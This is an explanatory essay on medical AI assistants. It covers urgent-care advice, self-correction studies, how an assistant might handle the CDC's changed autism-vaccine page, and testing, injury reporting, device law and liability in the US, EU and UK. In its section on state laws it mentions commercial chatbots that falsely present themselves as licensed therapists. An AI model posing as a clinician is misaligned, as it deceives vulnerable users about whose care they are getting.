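A useful warning would be specific to the answer and tell the reader what the assistant doesn't know, what to check and what to do. For example, the assistant could write to a parent asking about a rash, "I can't see the rash. If it doesn't fade under a glass, call an ambulance."

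### Sending the person to care

The assistant should tell the parent where to go, how soon, and what change would make it more urgent. If the child responds normally and the rash fades, the advice might be to call the pediatrician that day. If he doesn't respond normally, the assistant should tell the parent to call an ambulance and leave the discussion of autism for later.

A model in Bean's trial gave a British participant the Australian emergency number, so developers should take phone numbers from a checked list for the user's country instead of letting the model generate them. The vaccine chatbot tested by Hou and colleagues listed clinics and how to book, which probably helped willing parents act. Those details do little for a parent who can't afford the visit or get an appointment, so the assistant should also ask about these problems and suggest a free nurse line or a clinic with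 lower fees. It shouldn't send everyone to hospital, because that would fill emergency departments and people would learn to ignore its advice.

### Recording and correcting mistakes

The assistant should store the model version, the passages it used and the answers to its safety questions so that the developer can trace mistakes. If a source changes or a doctor reports an error, the developer could then find other people who received the same advice and send them a correction. Because health conversations are private, users would have to agree to this, and the records would need strong protection.

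People seem to trust a chatbot more when it corrects its own mistakes than when another source does. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with "Drew", a friendly chatbot that used GPT-4o for small talk. Drew repeated a health myth, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants then received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot or from a web page. All three reduced belief in the myth about equally. On a seven-point scale, Drew's trustworthiness averaged 5.59 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when the expert chatbot corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did.

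Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. But every participant saw an error, and the study compared only groups that received different corrections, so Drew may still have lost some trust. The reported statistics also appear to cover 102 people, not 120. A graceful apology could even restore more trust than an error-prone chatbot deserves, so the developer should publish how many errors it finds and how quickly it corrects them.

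### When the CDC and the medical societies disagree

Suppose the child recovers, and the parent writes again: "You told me vaccines don't cause autism. The CDC website says you're wrong." Until November 2025, an assistant could have settled this by citing the CDC. The old version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* stated that studies had found no link between autism and vaccines or any vaccine ingredient.

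On 19 November 2025, the CDC replaced that text. It now calls the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research hasn't ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" is still there, with an asterisk. According to KFF Health News, Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who cast a deciding vote for Kennedy's confirmation in committee, had said that Kennedy agreed to keep such statements on the site. The CDC edited its autism statement again in July 2026 but still described the claim as not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*).

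#### How strong each side's case is

The best argument for the new wording is that the word "vaccines" covers more than the MMR vaccine. The CDC points to reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Researchers have studied some vaccines less than others.

But "not ruled out" is a very weak standard, because no study can exclude every possible effect. The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that since 1998, independent researchers in seven countries had conducted more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people and found no link, according to Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). Other medical and patient groups also rejected the change, in *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy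 Groups* (2025), which the American Academy of Family Physicians published.

The CDC also applies its standard unevenly. It objects that the MMR studies are observational and can't prove causation, but cites an observational study based on parents' reports as a reason to suspect the hepatitis B vaccine. A large Danish study found no increased risk overall, but the CDC cites its higher rate of Asperger's syndrome in children born in certain years. Anyone who compares enough subgroups will find some differences by chance.

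For this parent, the disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest. The CDC acknowledges that major reviews found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, with a high strength of evidence, though it criticises the underlying studies. The health department has promised new research but had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026, according to *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

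#### Three rules an assistant could follow

A grounded assistant that treats the CDC as a top source could give two parents opposite answers, both citing the CDC. Search systems usually cut documents into short passages, so the assistant might retrieve only the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" or only the text below it, which disputes the heading. The assistant's developer needs a rule for handling such conflicts.

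| Rule | Accuracy on this question | Likely effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the agency | Poor, and it could change with each government | Protects the agency's authority whether or not its advice deserves it |
| Follow the weight of evidence | Good, if whoever weighs the evidence does it well | Fragile if the parent later discovers a disagreement that the assistant left out |
| Show the disagreement | Good only if the answer explains which side has better evidence | More open, but giving both sides equal space may spread doubt |

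The entries on trust are inferences from related research, not results of a trial comparing the three rules.

The rule of following the agency is easy to state and to check, and an elected government has a legitimacy that a technology company lacks. Many people would reasonably object to a company overruling public health officials. But the company would then repeat an agency's errors to everyone who asked, and an assistant used in many countries would have to choose a side when their governments disagreed. Many American pediatricians no longer follow this rule themselves. They say they can't send families to the CDC as a trusted source any more, and some have written their own guidance, as Brown (2026) reported in August in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*.

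Following the weight of evidence gives the parent the right answer, but deciding who should weigh it is difficult. A developer could defer to medical societies, but they can also be wrong, and some people already consider them partisan. If the assistant never mentions the CDC's position, the parent may feel that it hid something, as this parent's second message suggests.

Showing the disagreement avoids that, but two equal summaries would be false balance. According to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty*, fewer than 5% of adults considered the autism claim "definitely true", and most were unsure. Unsure readers could easily take an even-handed summary as confirmation that nobody knows. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, disagreement between an AI and a doctor made participants see more medical uncertainty.

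The assistant should probably combine the second and third rules, giving the answer first and the disagreement after it, so that the parent gets an accurate answer and can check every part of it. It could write: "No, vaccines don't cause autism. More than 40 studies covering millions of people have found no link. You're right that the CDC changed its website in November 2025. It now says studies haven't ruled out a link with infant vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups reject that change. Your son had the MMR vaccine, and even the CDC says major reviews found no association between it and autism. Your pediatrician can go through the studies with you."

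This approach justifiably lowers trust in the CDC's page on autism, but it needn't attack the agency as a whole. *@GrokSet* (2026) quotes an exchange in which someone who had been asking about thimerosal, a vaccine preservative that contains mercury, asked Grok whether the CDC was reliable. Grok replied that the agency had a strong track record but was "not flawless", and mentioned its communication during COVID-19. That summary is fair, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular claim.

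In some disagreements, both sides deserve equal treatment. When guidelines differ over whether to repeat emergency contraception after two hours or three, the assistant should give both limits and explain which is more cautious. *ARCagent* does something similar for chronic fatigue syndrome, showing where sets of diagnostic criteria conflict and citing each. Whether positions get equal treatment should depend on the evidence behind them, not on how many organisations hold them or how senior those organisations are.

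Developers could test whether an assistant follows this principle by swapping the names attached to the two positions. If the answer changes while the evidence stays the same, the assistant is responding to authority. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) uses a related design, in which a model rates a scientific claim, receives a conflicting claim attributed to a source of higher or lower authority, and then rates the original again. Developers should also publish their rule and let outside experts decide which disputes are one-sided, since a company that makes these decisions privately asks people to trust judgments they cannot check.

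### What outsiders can check

The ALLMTS developers are unusually open about their method. They describe each step, name the model and have released the 50 cases that they also gave to nurses. Outsiders can use those cases to test other systems, but they can't inspect the guidelines, which are commercial property, or the other 516 cases, which were not released.

Outsiders can check what a consumer chatbot shows on screen. Anyone can see the general disclaimer in ChatGPT or Gemini, and Ramaswamy and colleagues could test ChatGPT Health's suicide alerts. OpenAI's internal data on how its newer models handle urgent cases are harder to check. Users also can't tell from an answer which instructions the company gave the model, how it ranked its sources or how often it has had to correct similar advice.

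Outside tests also go out of date when a company changes its model. Chanda and colleagues used a model with downloadable weights partly for this reason, since a clinic can keep such a model on the version the researchers tested. Automated tests are not enough on their own. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* recommends using them early on to find common errors across many cases, and having clinicians review the tool before patients use it.

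## Testing, law and accountability for medical assistants

A parent can rely on a pediatrician without checking the doctor's reasoning partly because other people check it. A state board licenses the doctor, the hospital reviews serious errors, and a court can award damages if careless treatment injures the child. An ordinary chatbot in the United States gets much less oversight. No health regulator tests it before release, and its maker has no duty to tell the FDA when an answer hurts someone.

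### What a company should show before release

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes building evidence in three steps. Researchers test the model on past cases, then run it alongside ordinary care without anyone acting on its output, and finally compare it with ordinary care in a randomized trial. A consumer assistant doesn't work alongside a clinician, but researchers could carry out the second step on a nurse phone line by having the assistant read each call and comparing its advice with the nurse's.

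The primer also warns that evaluation criteria from acute care transfer poorly to consumer products, where users make decisions without a clinician. The most important test of a medical assistant before release is therefore a trial with ordinary people, like the one by Bean and colleagues. AI-simulated patients are no substitute, and McKinney and colleagues note that simulated patients usually need their own validation.

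A single accuracy score can hide the worst failures. If 5% of messages describe an emergency, an assistant that never sends anyone to hospital is right about urgency up to 95% of the time but misses every emergency. Developers should report the miss rate separately. Measuring it takes many emergency cases, and the disputed test of ChatGPT Health had four. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of handling 300 emergencies without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a company needs roughly 300 different emergencies, all handled correctly, to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If 5% of messages describe an emergency, that means collecting about 6,000 messages.

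The same arithmetic applies to each group of users. McKinney and colleagues recommend planning separate analyses by age, sex, race and ethnicity, because an average can hide a group for whom the model does badly. For a product sold worldwide, the analyses should also be separated by language. The same assurance in English, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi would require about 1,200 emergencies, which is expensive but not unreasonable for a product with millions of users.

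An independent team should then repeat the test. Because the answer format can change a triage score, the second team should try several formats, use patients' own wording and run each case more than once. The primer suggests fixing the model version, reducing the randomness of its output and starting each case in a fresh session. These steps make a study easier to reproduce but less like real use, since a parent cannot adjust those settings and may have been talking to the chatbot for an hour. Researchers should also test the product in the form the public gets.

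Nobody has settled how accurate a medical algorithm must be. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he says in Tanner (2026), *States split on regulating AI in medicine*.

### What a company should report afterwards

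Tests before release are likely to miss rare harms. If one health conversation in 10,000 ended in a serious injury, a 300-case test would almost certainly miss it, and researchers would have to follow about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At that rate, a service with a million health conversations a week would cause about 100 serious injuries weekly.

Developers can use a second model to screen conversations on that scale. McKinney and colleagues advise choosing this judge from a different model family, because models can score their own family's answers too highly. They also advise having people check a sample of its decisions. But the conversations don't show what happened after the user closed the app. A company could ask a random sample of users a week later whether they sought care and what the doctor found. It should also repeat its tests whenever it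 changes the model.

Makers of medical devices in the US must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products to the FDA, usually within 30 days. This rule does not cover chatbots that the FDA does not treat as devices, so there is no public count of injuries linked to them to compare with the many studies of their wrong answers.

Hospitals can commit to their own rules on AI without waiting for a law. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers such as NYU's do their own close checks of AI tools, but that it remains unclear who must make sure a tool keeps working. Owens thinks vendors should, and says "that's not always happening". A health department could go further by publishing a rule that a named person checks every AI-written text before it goes out. Outsiders could then see when the department broke the rule.

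### When US law treats a chatbot as a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
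2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The third condition matters most for chatbots. According to the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device. Software that lists possible diagnoses can therefore be a device when a parent uses it but not when a doctor does.

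| What the software does | Who reads it | Position under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Lists possible diagnoses from symptoms and lab results | Doctor | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Lists possible diagnoses from symptoms and lab results | Parent | Meets the definition of a device |
| Analyzes a photo of a rash to suggest a diagnosis | Doctor or parent | Device |
| Predicts long-term risk of heart trouble | Doctor | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
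| Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours | Doctor | Device, with FDA oversight |

A chatbot that answered the parent who asked about a fever and rash after the MMR vaccine would be acting as a medical device for several reasons. The parent is not a health professional, and the decision is urgent. A photo the parent uploaded would also count as a medical image, because the FDA includes pictures taken for other reasons if software analyzes them for a medical purpose.

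Yet the FDA does not regulate general chatbots this way. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said of products "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" that the agency was "not going to outrun that lion", though he would still guard against major safety concerns, according to MeriTalk's *FDA issues AI guidance for wearables, decision support tools*. The guidance also lets the agency choose not to enforce the rules for low-risk patient software, and a companion document covers products that promote general wellness. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, even low-risk software can come under oversight for reasons such as references to disease and claims that suggest clinical decisions. The FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this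 size.

Companies therefore have a strong reason to say that their product is not for diagnosis. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that this disclaimer should not settle the product's intended use. The FDA may infer intent from a product's design and from how the company knows people use it, and OpenAI knows that people ask about symptoms. The paper argues that if ChatGPT Health has no guardrails to stop such questions, diagnosis is part of its intended use.

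The inference from missing guardrails is the weak step in this argument. Search engine companies also knowingly let people look up symptoms, but few lawyers would call a search engine a device. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI put "Health" in the product's name and built it to read users' medical records. For now, the FDA does not in practice oversee general chatbots that answer health questions, but whether they meet the legal definition of a device is debatable.

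The FDA has not closed that gap. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI proposes judging risk by how far the software goes from informing people towards acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the paper does not settle which functions are devices or how much evidence each level of risk would need. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That approach suits a hospital, where staff may notice a bad outcome, better than an app that someone uses alone.

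*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes no policy, according to the FDA's page for the paper. Comments on it closed on 19 October. MedTech Dive reported that by September the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI.

### The line in the EU and the UK

European law also classifies software as a medical device according to the maker's purpose, but it relies more on what the maker writes on the label, in the instructions and in advertising to establish that purpose. General-purpose software does not become a device just because people use it in health care. Software that a company sells to inform diagnosis or treatment is a device, and it usually needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency takes a similar view of language models, so a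 model that a developer adapts or advertises for a medical purpose is likely to be a device there too. In both places, a triage assistant sold under a medical name is probably a device, but an ordinary chatbot probably does not become one by answering a question about a rash.

When a company builds such an assistant on a general model, the model can do far more than the company intends. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* argues that the EU's device rules require developers to identify the intended users, the ways people might use the system and the new hazards these create before choosing how to adapt the model.

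The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices that use AI. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the *National Law Review*. The existing device rules apply in the meantime.

### Fake clinicians, AI therapy and labels

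Some newer laws address trust directly by forbidding companies to present AI as a licensed clinician. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bans AI developers and deployers from using titles, letters or phrases that imply a licensed person is giving the care or advice. The ban covers a chatbot's replies as well as its advertising, and the state boards that license health professionals can enforce it. A chatbot named "Dr. Alex" that gave Californians medical advice would risk violating this law even if every answer were correct.

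William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Law360 reports that a Pennsylvania state investigator signed up for Character.ai, where people chat with invented characters, to see how it behaved. The American Medical Association has asked Congress for a national ban on chatbots that present themselves as licensed clinicians, and wants lawmakers to clarify when AI tools are medical devices.

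Other states restrict what AI may do in therapy, however it is labeled. An Illinois law of 2025 bars companies from offering AI therapy and stops licensed therapists from handing treatment decisions to AI, though they may use it for paperwork. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) lists Rhode Island and California among the states with rules on AI use, patient consent and bias in 2026. Tanner reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 health AI bills in the first half of the year, and that governors had signed 33 of them across 22 states by the end of July.

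Federal and state rules can contradict each other. The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer digital health products without prior authorization while they collect data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. A service accepted into the federal pilot could be unlawful in Illinois. The Justice Department may also challenge the state laws themselves, since a December 2025 executive order authorized it to contest AI laws it considers too burdensome. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) describes wide differences between states on chatbot disclosure and mental health.

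The EU relies more on disclosure. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. This would apply to a supplement seller in France who posts a deepfake video of an invented doctor. Developers must also mark AI-made images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect, though the 2026 amendment allowed extra time for systems already on the market.

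Labels will probably stop few fraudsters. The people who copied David Taylor-Robinson's face were already deceiving viewers, and were hard to identify. Platforms could use the hidden marks to find such videos, but only if the seller's tools add them and nobody removes them. The experiments on AI disclosure suggest that an honest hospital that labels its work may lose trust. The Act reduces that problem for written material, because a health agency does not have to label an AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

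### Federal tests of AI in physicians' work

While states were restricting AI, the federal government was testing how much of a doctor's job AI can take over. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025) describes a general shift from reducing risk under President Biden to deploying AI rapidly under President Trump.

In ADVOCATE, the largest federal test, teams will build two AI agents to help heart disease patients with medication, symptoms and appointments between visits. The program aims for FDA authorization in about three years, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Healthcare Agencies Prepare for Agentic AI*. The government plans more than $50 million in research awards for conversational AI in this field and is working on a legal route for independent AI physicians, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Trump administration pushes for AI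 physicians*. Officials compare the process to the slow move of self-driving cars from test tracks to public roads. Because ADVOCATE requires FDA authorization, its agents would undergo a review that consumer chatbots do not go through.

Federal payments could draw more companies into that review. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a federal plan to guarantee payment for AI-enabled devices. A chatbot maker that wanted these payments might have to accept that its product is a device.

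Utah is further along, with federal support. Its pilot with the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, which helps patients who cannot easily get an appointment. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement. Anderson gives the example of a patient whose latest blood results might call for a different dose. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that the state agencies in charge declined to stop the pilot, citing safeguards in the agreement. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October the state approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

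In November, a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every Doctronic renewal. This phase resembles the silent testing described in the primer, and its most useful result would be how often the practitioner overruled the AI and why. A high rate of agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks if practitioners approve requests out of habit. *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*, a June 2026 report, says neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine.

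### Who is liable when an answer injures someone

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that a child's fever and rash are a normal reaction to a vaccine, but the child has meningitis. If a pediatrician had carelessly given that advice, the parent could sue for malpractice. A doctor who repeated the chatbot's mistake could generally be sued too, because using a tool does not remove the duty of care. A hospital that offered the chatbot to patients might also be liable for choosing or supervising it badly.

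If the parent used a consumer chatbot at home, there is usually no doctor to sue. CAFE's *Your Doctor Has a Fiduciary Duty to You* stresses that doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, which chatbots do not have. The parent would have to sue the developer, arguing that it was negligent or that the chatbot was a defective product. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.ai to proceed in a case about a teenager's suicide, but that early ruling did not decide whether the company was at fault.

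The parent would also have to prove that going to hospital sooner would have prevented the injury. The developer could reply that it had told people in its terms of use not to rely on the chatbot for diagnosis. In the US, a developer may be liable, but an injured user cannot count on compensation, and often nobody else is responsible.

FDA regulation of chatbots might not make suing easier. The Supreme Court has ruled that the agency's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. Most devices take a less demanding route that gives makers much less protection from lawsuits, so the effect would depend on which route chatbots took.

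The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes claims easier and expressly includes software and AI. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that a defect was at least likely. British product liability law dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software supplied online.

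### How strict the rules should be

The best argument against strict rules is that people will ask somewhere, and the alternatives may be worse. If device law led a company to make its chatbot refuse every question about symptoms, some people who cannot afford or reach a doctor would turn to influencers or a less careful chatbot. *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, from the advocacy group Free the People, adds that the current rules punish improvement, because a company that made its chatbot better at diagnosis would take on more legal risk. This is a fair criticism of a system that depends so heavily on a maker's stated purpose. But the group supports it by claiming that AI consistently beats most doctors, which is little evidence of how well untrained people do when they use a chatbot. The trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that such people might lose little if a chatbot refused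 to answer, at least with 2024 models.

In *Solidarity or Segregation?*, Barnhart argues that chatbots do not solve the access problem, and that ChatGPT Health could widen gaps in care by appearing to meet needs that it leaves unmet. That could happen if politicians treated chatbots as a substitute for clinics, but it is a weaker reason to deny uninsured people the answers a chatbot can give them now.

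Loose rules give the least protection from a medical assistant's wrong answers to the people least able to see a doctor. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told Law360 that the FDA is giving companies "carte blanche" even though Congress gave it authority to act. Doctors quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer in June 2026 feared misdiagnoses and a loss of clinical judgement as chatbots moved further into care.

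The two sides disagree mostly about approval before release, which is the rule most likely to keep a useful product from people. Other duties would restrict access much less. A company could have to report serious injuries, publish how often its chatbot misses emergencies and keep it from posing as a doctor, and the chatbot could still answer a parent's question about a rash. Tools that prescribe or tell people what to do in urgent cases could require full testing before release, much as the FDA's two scales of risk imply. Injuries may still go unreported because a company may never learn that a user was hurt, and some firms might stop looking for injuries if each discovery created legal trouble. Regulators could discourage this by penalising concealment more heavily than reported errors.
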